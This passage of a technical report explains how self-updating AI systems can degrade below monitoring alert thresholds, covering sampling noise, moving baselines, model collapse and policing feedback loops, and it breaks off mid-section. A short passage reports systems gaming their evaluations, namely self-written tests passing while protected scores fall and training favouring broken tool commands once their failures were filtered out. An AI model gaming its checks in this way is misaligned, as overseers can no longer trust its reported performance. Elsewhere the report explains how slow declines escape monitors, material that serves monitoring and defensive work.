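# Slow Degradation Below Alert Thresholds in Self-Updating AI Systems

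## How a system can get worse without raising an alarm

Slow degradation below alert thresholds is a decline in an AI system's performance in steps too small for any single check to raise an alarm. It mainly concerns self-updating systems, whose model, memory or settings keep changing after release in response to data, whether or not a person approves each change. An alert threshold is a fixed limit on a monitored measure such as accuracy, and crossing it notifies a person. Such thresholds are good at detecting sudden failures but much worse at detecting a small decline with every update, which can happen when a model trains on its own outputs (model collapse) or on data that its own decisions produced.

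A self-updating system acts, collects data on the results, is updated using that data, and then acts again. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle in Composer, a coding assistant from the company Cursor. Cursor serves one version of the model to programmers, turns their reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the model's weights, runs the new version through test suites to look for "significant regressions", and deploys it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor's own comparisons showed that this improved the product, with users sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, so Composer is not an example of overall decline. But a check for significant regressions lets small ones through, and a five-hour cycle allows about 1,700 updates a year.

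A system can get worse even if its weights never change. Most deployed language models keep fixed parameters, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn on the job. But an agent built on such a model may rewrite its memory, its library of skills or its workflow rules. In each round the survey describes, the agent carries out a task, feedback yields candidate updates, a selection rule picks one or none, and any chosen update is added to the agent before the next task. Each choice can look sensible on its own while the series adds up to drift.

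### Gradual drift and other kinds of change

In this report, gradual drift means a series of small changes in one direction. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call a smooth change, such as a steady decline in quality, "incremental" and use "gradual" for a period in which old and new conditions mix. A sudden fault is a single jump, such as a broken data feed that lowers accuracy by ten points overnight.

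A frozen model also loses accuracy slowly, as the world comes to differ from the data it learned from. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) says that without continuous human oversight this decline "progresses silently". Retraining is the usual fix for a frozen model, but in a self-updating system it may be the cause, and the falling score looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to keep the original version and run it alongside the current one on the same new cases. If the original still gets 92% right and the current version gets 88%, the updates caused the decline. If both get 88%, the world has changed and the updates have not helped.

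Many changes to a deployed system or its data do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of a two-class problem in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30% after release. The features that separate the classes stay the same, so a good classifier remains good, but a monitor that checks for any shift in the data will raise an alarm. An improvement can also set off an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor of how well a model's stated probabilities match outcomes, and notes that it may raise an alarm when those probabilities become more accurate.

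Podkopaev and Ramdas define a shift as harmful when it raises the error rate above its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also measures harm as an excess over a fixed nominal risk. The tolerance sensibly excludes harmless changes, but it also lets a slow decline continue without an alarm until the total loss exceeds it. With a tolerance of five percentage points, an error rate that rises by 0.1 point a week counts as benign for 50 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's version for drifting data would take even longer to raise an alarm, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. In a steady decline, that average rises only half as much as the current error, so it would take about 100 weeks to exceed the tolerance.

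### Noise, sigma and a running example

For example, a classifier that sorts customer messages might get 92% of them right at release. Each week reviewers grade a random sample of 400 of its decisions. The sample contains 32 errors on average, but it may contain 27 one week and 38 the next, even though the classifier hasn't changed. This variation is sampling noise, and its usual size is sigma, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy when the classifier stays the same. Here sigma is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 1.36 percentage points.

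The team sets its alert at 87.9%, three sigma (about 4.1 points) below 92%. While the classifier is unchanged, it is "in control" and every alarm is false. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the standard figures for limits three sigma above and below the average. A stable process with normally distributed readings crosses one of these limits 0.27% of the time, so the average number of checks before an alarm, called the average run length, is about 370. An alert that responds only to drops has half that chance of a false alarm, so the team would get one about every 740 weeks, or 14 years.

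Now suppose the updates lower the classifier's true accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every week. One week's loss raises the expected number of errors in the sample from 32 to 32.4. True accuracy takes about 41 weeks to reach the limit, though chance may trigger the alarm sooner. By week 20, true accuracy is down to 90%, and that week's sample has about an 8% chance of falling below the limit. The number of checks between the start of the decline and the alarm is the detection delay, and the system keeps getting worse for users throughout it. By contrast, the ten-point overnight fault would almost certainly show up in the next weekly sample.

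The 92% in this set-up is a fixed reference taken from past performance. Many monitors instead use a moving reference, such as last month's average, which the team or the software replaces as the system updates.

### Three routes past the alert

A system can get worse without triggering an alert because each decline is small relative to the noise, because the baseline it is compared with shifts along with it, or because the metric does not capture the harm. Any one of these is enough, as small changes to the example show.

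The classifier as described escapes detection only because each step is small relative to the sample. Its reference stays at 92% and the reviewers grade the right thing, but they grade too few cases to detect one week's loss. Hinder and colleagues explain that telling two averages apart requires the error in the estimates to be smaller than the gap between them, so smaller shifts require more data. Sigma shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the reviewers would have to grade roughly 660,000 cases a week for a single week's loss of 0.1 point to be a three-sigma event. Looking at short stretches of data makes detection harder still. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows suit sudden drift but may miss gradual change.

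An alert that compares each week's accuracy with the average of the previous four weeks can miss a slow decline, even if reviewers grade every decision and there is no sampling noise. If the alert goes off at a drop of one percentage point and accuracy falls by 0.1 point a week, each week is only 0.25 point below the average. The alert doesn't go off for as long as the decline continues at that rate, and after two years accuracy has fallen from 92% to 81.6%. With the same one-point limit and a fixed reference of 92%, the alert would have gone off in week ten.

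A live monitor at the American retailer Target can miss a slow decline. The system, described in *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026), runs every four hours and uses a language model to score the relevance of search results and product recommendations from 1 to 10. One check looks for abrupt drops. Another, meant to detect slow erosion, warns when the average scores for the last 7 days and the last 30 days differ by at least 1.0 point. The midpoints of those windows are 11.5 days apart, so a steady fall of less than about 0.09 point a day never triggers the warning. A fall of 0.05 point a day would lower the score by three points in two months while the gap stayed below 0.6. A parallel check on the share of low-scoring items might catch such a fall, but it compares the same two windows and so can also miss a sufficiently slow decline. Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds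 as initial heuristics and have not yet measured detection delay or false alerts. They also recommend periodically re-scoring a fixed set of cases, which guards against changes in the scoring model but not against a slow decline in the recommendations.

Teams have reasons to update the baseline they compare new versions against. Seasons and product ranges change, and a baseline from two years ago may describe a business that no longer exists. But when the baseline moves, each version only has to resemble the recent past, so a series of replacements can get steadily worse. Statisticians call this pattern bio-creep.

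An overall average can also hide harm when there is no noise, the reference is fixed and the damage arrives in one large step. Suppose a single update cuts accuracy from 92% to 74% for the tenth of customers who write in a second language, and raises it to 94% for everyone else. Overall accuracy is still exactly 92%. Something similar happened at Target, where an error in one step of a recommendation algorithm spoiled the results for slow-selling items in a few categories. Those items made up so little of the traffic that total clicks or sales could easily have diluted the signal, as Nesen and colleagues observe. The defect came to light because relevance alerts clustered in those categories. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents' losses of earlier abilities were concentrated in a few update histories, so average performance could improve while individual agents got severely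 worse.

Unlike frozen models, self-updating systems can distort the measures used to evaluate them. A system that writes its own tests may pass more of them after a revision even though its performance on a protected evaluation has fallen. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists this as an established failure. Cursor had a related problem when its training pipeline discarded every interaction in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Training then favoured broken commands on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted. Engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The filter affected the training reward, not an alert, but any dashboard built on the same filtered data would also have missed those failures. Training also pushed Composer towards asking questions instead of making risky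 edits, but Jackson and colleagues report that monitoring caught the resulting drop in the rate of edits.

### Why a tighter limit raises false alarms

The obvious response is to move the limit closer to 92%. The calculations below use the running example, with the same 400 cases a week and an alert only on drops.

| Limit below 92% | Weeks until true accuracy reaches it | Average weeks between false alarms if nothing changes |
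|---|---|---|
| 4.1 points (three sigma) | 41 | 741 |
| 2.7 points (two sigma) | 27 | 44 |
| 1.4 points (one sigma) | 14 | 6 |
| 0.1 point (one week's loss) | 1 | 2 |

Lowering the alert limit from three sigma to two detects the decline 14 weeks sooner but produces about 17 times as many false alarms. A limit set at the size of a single week's loss triggers nearly every other week on a healthy classifier, and its alarms carry almost no information. Every limit involves this tradeoff if the alert judges each reading alone. CUSUM and EWMA charts do better with the same data because they accumulate evidence over many readings. Three sigma is only a convention. The lecturer in a process-control class published by MIT OpenCourseWare tells students there is "nothing magic" about it, and that the right limit depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a bad part.

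*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) shows how an alert limit set within the range of normal noise causes false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income data in which nothing changed. One of the measures tested was the population stability index, a common score that compares the histogram of new data with a reference histogram. At the usual limit of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200, because larger samples are less noisy. Singh also concludes that a stricter significance level reduces false alarms for other detectors but makes them less sensitive. This conclusion is less well supported than the result on sample size, because the paper's appendix lists identical false-alarm counts with and without the stricter level at one sample size.

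People have to answer the alarms, which pushes teams toward fewer alerts. At Target, Nesen and colleagues deployed a version of their scoring prompt partly because it reduced alerts to a number the reviewers could handle. On their benchmark, the share of items flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, and the share of bad recommendations caught fell from 75% to 58%. There is little agreed guidance on how to balance catching problems against reviewers' workload. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice and detecting degradation and drift as a barrier. One workshop participant asked how monitoring for drift changes when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter, and in a self-updating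 system that loop may close every few hours.

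## Models trained on their own outputs

Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality or variety in models that train on the outputs of earlier models. It can happen even if the world stays the same and nobody makes a mistake, because every model learns from a limited sample and passes its sampling errors on to the next. The simplest example is repeatedly refitting a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit.

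### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

Suppose real data follow a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and a model consists of an estimated mean and an estimated variance. The first model is fitted to M real data points. Its mean is their average, x̄, and its variance is their average squared distance from x̄. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, meaning the Gaussian that makes those points most probable. Each later model is fitted in the same way, using only M new points drawn from the previous model.

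The fitted variance is a little too small on average, because x̄ lies closer to the sampled points than the true mean does. In symbols,

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

The sum Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² equals Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)². The expected value of Σ(xᵢ − μ)² is Mv, and the expected value of M(x̄ − μ)² is v because the average of M points has variance v/M. The expected value of Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is therefore (M − 1)v, and dividing by M gives an expected fitted variance of v(1 − 1/M). Each later fit shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after n generations it is v(1 − 1/M)ⁿ. With M = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation.

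| Generations | Expected variance, share of original | Matching standard deviation | Points beyond three original standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 in 370 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 1 in 620 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.5% | 1 in 1.4 million |

The last column assumes that the fitted mean hasn't moved and that the variance equals its expected value. Ten generations remove about 10% of the variance but 40% of the extreme cases.

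Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays at v, but in almost any single run the variance shrinks towards zero. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and long products of such factors usually shrink (a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%). A few runs with very large variances keep the average at v. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that with this correction and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The maximum-likelihood version has a similar gap between the average and the typical run. After 100 generations with M = 100, the expected variance is 37% of the original, but the median run keeps only about 13%. The median matters more to a company than the average over many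 hypothetical runs, because the company runs only one system.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Shumailov and colleagues also analysed data that fall into separate categories, using a model that exactly copies the proportions in its sample. If each generation has 100 samples, a category that makes up 10% of the data will be missing from about one generation in 38,000. A category that makes up 1% will be missing from 37% of generations. Once a category is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it can't come back. If the process continues long enough, only one category survives. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

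The early stage is easy to miss in an average score. Suppose that 1% of the messages in the running example concern a rare topic, and that the classifier gets 80% of those right at release. If retraining on its own labels reduces that accuracy to zero, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. That is less than one sigma (1.36 points) for the weekly sample, which contains about four messages on the rare topic.

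### The OPT-125m experiment

Research on model collapse largely starts from a paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published in *Nature* after a 2023 preprint. Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every 64-token block of the original text with 64 tokens of its own (a token is a word or part of a word). These continuations formed a dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They repeated the process for about nine generations and ran each experiment five times.

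In one condition, the later generations got none of the original training data. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. The first would be a 40% increase, which agrees with Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who read the preprint's curve as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model. The second, from a starting value of 34, would be a larger increase than that. In the other condition, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance got only slightly worse. This condition used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping real text.

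The generated text changed in two opposite ways that the average perplexity did not show. A growing share was text that the first model rated as highly probable, so variety fell. A growing minority was text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while generation nine produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To test whether repetition was the cause, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity got worse, doubling compared with the original.

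The prompts always came from real text, which made this test gentler than a fully closed loop. But the models generated text by beam search, which made it harsher, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so drops unusual text before any retraining.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Whether models collapse depends largely on what happens to the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each generation produced a new dataset as large as the original. In one arm, the new dataset replaced the previous data, and in the other it was added to a growing pool that included the original stories. The table gives the loss on held-out stories. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so 1.82 means a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91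 about 18.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling mostly likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

Replacement made every model worse, and did so much faster when sampling favoured likely words. Accumulation made every model slightly better, partly because it gave later models more data and more training steps. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replacement dataset grow to the same size, the GPT-2 loss at generation 4 was 2.18, still clearly worse than at the start. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic too.

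In linear regression, an exact formula gives the error when each generation's data replace the last and when they accumulate. If the first model's error is E, replacement gives an error of nE after n generations, because every round adds fresh noise and nothing removes it. If the data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds E/i² to the error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100E with replacement and 1.63E with accumulation. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic sets gives about 5.2E, and this error keeps growing with the logarithm of n.

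Accumulation therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, since an error of 1.64E is still 64% larger than the first model's. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, find the same ceiling for estimating an average, and point out that keeping the first estimate and ignoring all later data would do better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

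Models can also lose rare features when trained on accumulated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the test error rose slowly and the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The same model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them. Counting how often glasses appeared in the generated faces would therefore have revealed a decline, even though a test of the model's ability to reproduce them would have shown little change.

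*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives more general conditions under which accumulation is enough. The theorem covers maximum-likelihood fitting under regularity assumptions that Barzilai and Shamir say neural networks mostly satisfy, at least approximately. If the number of samples per round grows at least as fast as some power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, then with high probability every model in the series stays close to the truth, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. This requirement grows slowly. If the power is two, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 takes four times as many samples per round. The theorem assumes an exact fit, but small optimisation errors did little harm in their experiments.

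A system that discards its old data can still collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a simple statistical model of language, collapse always happens when the training data are entirely synthetic. A product that retrains on a rolling window, such as the last 90 days, discards old data even if the web as a whole accumulates it. Whether the product collapses depends on how much of each window comes from outside the system.

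### "Strong" collapse from a small synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion: as little as 1% synthetic data can be enough for collapse. They mean something different by the word. They study a model that trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and ask whether its error keeps falling as the dataset grows. For linear regression with few features relative to the data, the error is approximately

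noise variance × d/n + p²c²

where d is the number of input features, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared gap between synthetic and real labels. More data shrink the d/n term towards zero but leave p²c² untouched. Unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero, the error stops improving at that floor.

If the noise variance and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1% gives an error floor of 0.0001. The ordinary error only gets that low with 10,000 examples per feature, so a smaller project would not notice the floor. At a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, and 100 examples per feature are enough to reach it. In experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Dohmatob and colleagues saw improvement slow and then stop as the synthetic share rose. When they trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement,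 but they did not observe the plateau they expect.

An alert for falling accuracy would not fire during this kind of collapse, because accuracy never falls. Instead, the system doesn't improve as it should with the extra data. To detect this, a team would have to compare the system with a version trained only on real data.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's outputs: its variance goes to zero, whole groups of cases vanish or blend together, the rare tail disappears, or the model produces things that never occurred in real data. The eighth, used by Dohmatob and colleagues, is a change in how much extra data help.

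Researchers can disagree about whether the same error curve shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

For a Gaussian repeatedly refitted to its own samples, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the fitted mean moves a random amount at every refit, not because variance is lost. The result also depends on how the variance is estimated. With maximum likelihood, which divides by the sample size M rather than M − 1, the steps shrink along with the variance, and the expected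 squared drift of the mean never exceeds the original variance. A Gaussian that loses nearly all its variance can therefore count as collapsed or not, depending on the definition of collapse and the choice of divisor.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios are easy to avoid but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Their conclusion concerns large models pretrained on web data, where datasets grow and old data remain available. It is less reassuring for a product that trains only on recent data. Schaeffer and coauthor Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

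### Mixing in fresh real data

Many self-updating systems get some fresh real data in every round of training. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyzes how errors build up under these conditions in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. If a fraction α of each round's training data is fresh and the errors are small, an error made m rounds ago has weight (1 − α)²ᵐ, up to constant factors. An error from ten rounds ago therefore keeps 12% of its weight if 10% of the data is fresh, and less than a millionth if 50% is.

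With these weights, if every round adds the same error, the total error rises and then levels off. With 10% fresh data, it levels off at about 5.3 times the error of a single round and takes 11 rounds to get 90% of the way there. With 50% fresh data, it levels off at 1.3 times. As the total rises, the model moves further from the real world, but the gap between each new model and the data it has just trained on stays the same. A check on how well each update fits its own training data would therefore show no change.

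In a 20-generation test on artificial data, Khelifa and colleagues found that outputs stayed stable with 90% fresh data, spread out moderately with 50%, and spread out more and more with 10%. The spread shrinks in the Gaussian example but grew here, so a monitor that checks only for falling variety would have missed the change.

Amin and colleagues study accumulated data in which each new batch is part natural and part synthetic, and nobody can tell which is which. When they estimate an average, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, as long as no more than half of each batch is synthetic. Above half, the error falls more slowly. At 90% synthetic, halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. For classification, they show that the standard method, which chooses the rule with the fewest errors on all the data so far, can stop improving once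 more than half of the new labels are synthetic. Other algorithms still reach the right answer at any level of contamination, given unlimited computation.

Their set-up also shows why incoming labels are a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the previous version of the classifier in the running example supplied 90% of the new labels and people supplied the rest. If an update changes nothing, the classifier agrees with all of its own labels and 92% of the human ones, for a measured accuracy of 99.2%. If its true accuracy were only 70%, the measured accuracy would still be 97%, so a 22-point drop would appear as a drop of 2.2 points. Labels from outside the loop, such as those in a frozen test set, would show the full drop.

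The source of the outside data matters as well as the amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) considers several models that train on each other's outputs. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By this definition, a model that trains only on its own outputs collapses, and so does any model that takes data from it, even one that also has a stable source. A company that buys synthetic data therefore needs to know what the supplier's model trained on.

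### Checking synthetic data before training on it

Developers often filter synthetic data before using it, for example with a stronger model or human reviewers. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an image generator that started from only 500 real handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images, the generator produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly and lost variety.

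The filter works because it brings in information from outside the loop, but its own errors limit the improvement. In Yi and colleagues' theoretical version, which again uses linear regression, the verifier's estimate of the right answer is slightly wrong. It accepts synthetic data points that are close enough to its own predictions. In the first rounds this removes bad data, and the model improves. But over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's answer instead of the true one, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse. Yi and colleagues saw this pattern in experiments with regression, digits and a small language model that summarised news.

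Here overall quality improves early, which makes a later decline easy to miss. The share of outputs that the verifier accepts doesn't help detect the decline, because in the regression model that share is highest when the model has copied the verifier's error exactly. Exposing this bias would require a second verifier with different errors or a sample of real cases.

### Forecasting the loss of rare cases

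Even a count of rare cases can be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained generators on mixtures of real data and the previous generator's outputs, some of which they had altered with random noise. One test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and accessories, with bags as the rare group. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed typical bags away from the centre of the "bag" category, but it had also pushed other items across the category's boundary, which kept the count up.

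Zhang and colleagues also show how to forecast this without running the whole loop many times. They count a run as a failure if the typical rare cases fall below half of their original share after six rounds. They use probability theory to calculate the exact chance of each possible number of rare cases in the next training set, and separate one-round training runs to measure how a model responds to each number. They then chain these results over six rounds to calculate the chance of failure.

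In two-dimensional tests, the forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average for nine of ten model types. For the tenth, the error was 16 points because that model's response to its data kept changing from round to round. A short trial over several rounds showed signs of this beforehand. The main test had only 128 training examples per round, so the numbers won't apply to large systems, but the approach suits a team that wants to estimate the risk before switching on automatic retraining.

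### Other early signs

A system that chooses its own input variables can start choosing the wrong ones before its predictions get worse. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied models that first select the most relevant variables and then make predictions from them. They used a biological dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, and had each generation label the data for the next. The selected variables drifted away from those that real labels would have picked. Once the system drops a useful variable, later tuning cannot bring it back. Accumulating data helps only if the useful variables still rank above the others in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, more data reinforces the wrong order. The overlap between the current selection and the original one is easy to track, and it can fall before the final error noticeably rises.

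*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists several signals to watch for in text: common words become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and performance on rare names and topics gets worse early on. Fluency tends to survive longest, according to *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), so a model's output may still read well while becoming less factually accurate. The SynthSentry tool scores a body of text on its range of vocabulary, its share of rare phrases, and how closely several small language models agree on its predictability. In a small test, the tool could rank texts by how much synthetic material they contained, but models fine-tuned on those texts showed no loss of accuracy attributable to the contamination.

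That suggests text statistics can change while accuracy stays flat. But the synthetic text came from a single generation, not a loop, so the test can't show how early the statistics would change in a self-updating system. With a simple threshold, Myakala and colleagues also got four times as many false alarms as they had allowed for, and they needed a separate set of clean text to bring the rate close to its target.

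## Decisions that shape the next training data: policing and recommendation

A system can distort its own training data even if it generates none of it. A lender's model learns who repays only from people who got a loan, so its past decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. Its decisions can also change the borrowers. If the lender charges someone a high interest rate because the model predicts a default, the extra cost makes a default more likely. These two feedback loops need different remedies. Selection affects only which outcomes are recorded, so a team that knows how the system selected its cases can correct the data. When decisions change people's behavior, the data may accurately record outcomes that the system itself made worse.

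### Patrols and discoveries in an urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes go into the data for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls.

In an urn model of policing, one officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. The model generously assumes that the officer finds crime in each district at its true rate.

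Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in both districts. The right estimate of A's share of crime is then 50%, but the share of red balls settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so in half of all runs one district ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. With ten of each, 37% of runs still end outside the range from 40% to 60%. If 60% of the crime in the old records was in A, the final share averages 60%, however long the process runs. New data never correct the starting error, because each district's discoveries rise and fall with its patrols. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin every day would learn the true rates.

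Now suppose that B's rate is 11% and A's is still 10%, so that B has 52.4% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of the balls goes to 100%. With patrols split evenly, B supplies 52.4% of discoveries. Once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8% of discoveries. B's share of discoveries always exceeds its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising toward 100%.

That limit can be extremely far off. Leaving chance aside, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour needs about 1,400 discoveries to reach 60% black and about 350 billion to reach 90%, because each new record changes the shares less as old records accumulate. Drift in software that trains only on recent data does not slow down in this way. If records drop out after 180 days on average, and the city makes enough visits for chance to matter little, B's share of patrols starts at 50%, rises by about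 0.09 percentage points a week, and passes 90% in just under 12 years. This drift is gradual, at about the pace of the classifier in the running example.

An alert on crimes found per patrol would miss it. The table shows what the department would see as patrols move to B, whose true share of crime stays at 52.4%.

| Patrols sent to B | Crimes found per 100 visits | B's share of recorded crime |
|---|---|---|
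| 50% | 10.5 | 52.4% |
| 70% | 10.7 | 72.0% |
| 90% | 10.9 | 90.8% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 100% |

The hit rate rises slightly as the estimate gets worse. If the two districts had equal crime rates, the hit rate would stay at exactly 10 for any split. Comparing the forecast with recorded crime doesn't reveal the error either. Patrols go where the forecast predicts crime and record the crime they find there, so the forecast and the records agree closely at every stage.

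Whether this counts as getting worse depends on what the police want. A department that only wants to find as many crimes as possible per visit should send everyone to B. Ensign and colleagues chose a different goal, patrols in proportion to crime, reasoning that a force just large enough to stop all crime would need that split. But even the first department would eventually have a problem, because with no officers in A, it would not notice if A's rate rose to 15%.

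### Weighting discoveries by patrol share

Ensign and colleagues correct the estimate by giving less weight to discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. In the urn, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball, and adds the new one only if the two draws differ in colour. Let p be the share of red balls, and λA and λB the crime rates. The chance of adding a red ball in any round is then

p × λA × (1 − p)

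and the chance of adding a black one is

(1 − p) × λB × p

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so red and black balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB however patrols are currently split, and the estimate settles at the true ratio.

A department could instead keep every discovery and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, a standard method for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, where the true rates are 10% and 11%. They find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A accounts for 89% of the raw count. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 100 and 110, which matches the ratio of the true rates.

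Weighting removes the bias but not the noise. B's figure rests on 11 discoveries, and chance alone typically moves that number by about three, so the weighted figure of 110 could easily have been 80 or 140. The fewer patrols a district gets, the noisier its estimate becomes, and a district with no patrols has no discoveries to weight. The method also requires a log of where officers went, and it can't correct for how they behave once they arrive. If officers record twice as many offences per visit in one district because they police it more strictly, that factor of two remains after weighting. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may stop working when discoveries don't track true crime rates.

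### The Oakland simulations

The best-known test of this loop on real police records is a simulation of Oakland, California, by Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?* They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, which borrows from models of earthquakes and aftershocks. Each place has a baseline crime rate μ, and each recorded crime raises the predicted rate there for a while:

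predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω × time since the crime)

Here θ sets the size of the increase and ω sets how quickly it fades. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes.

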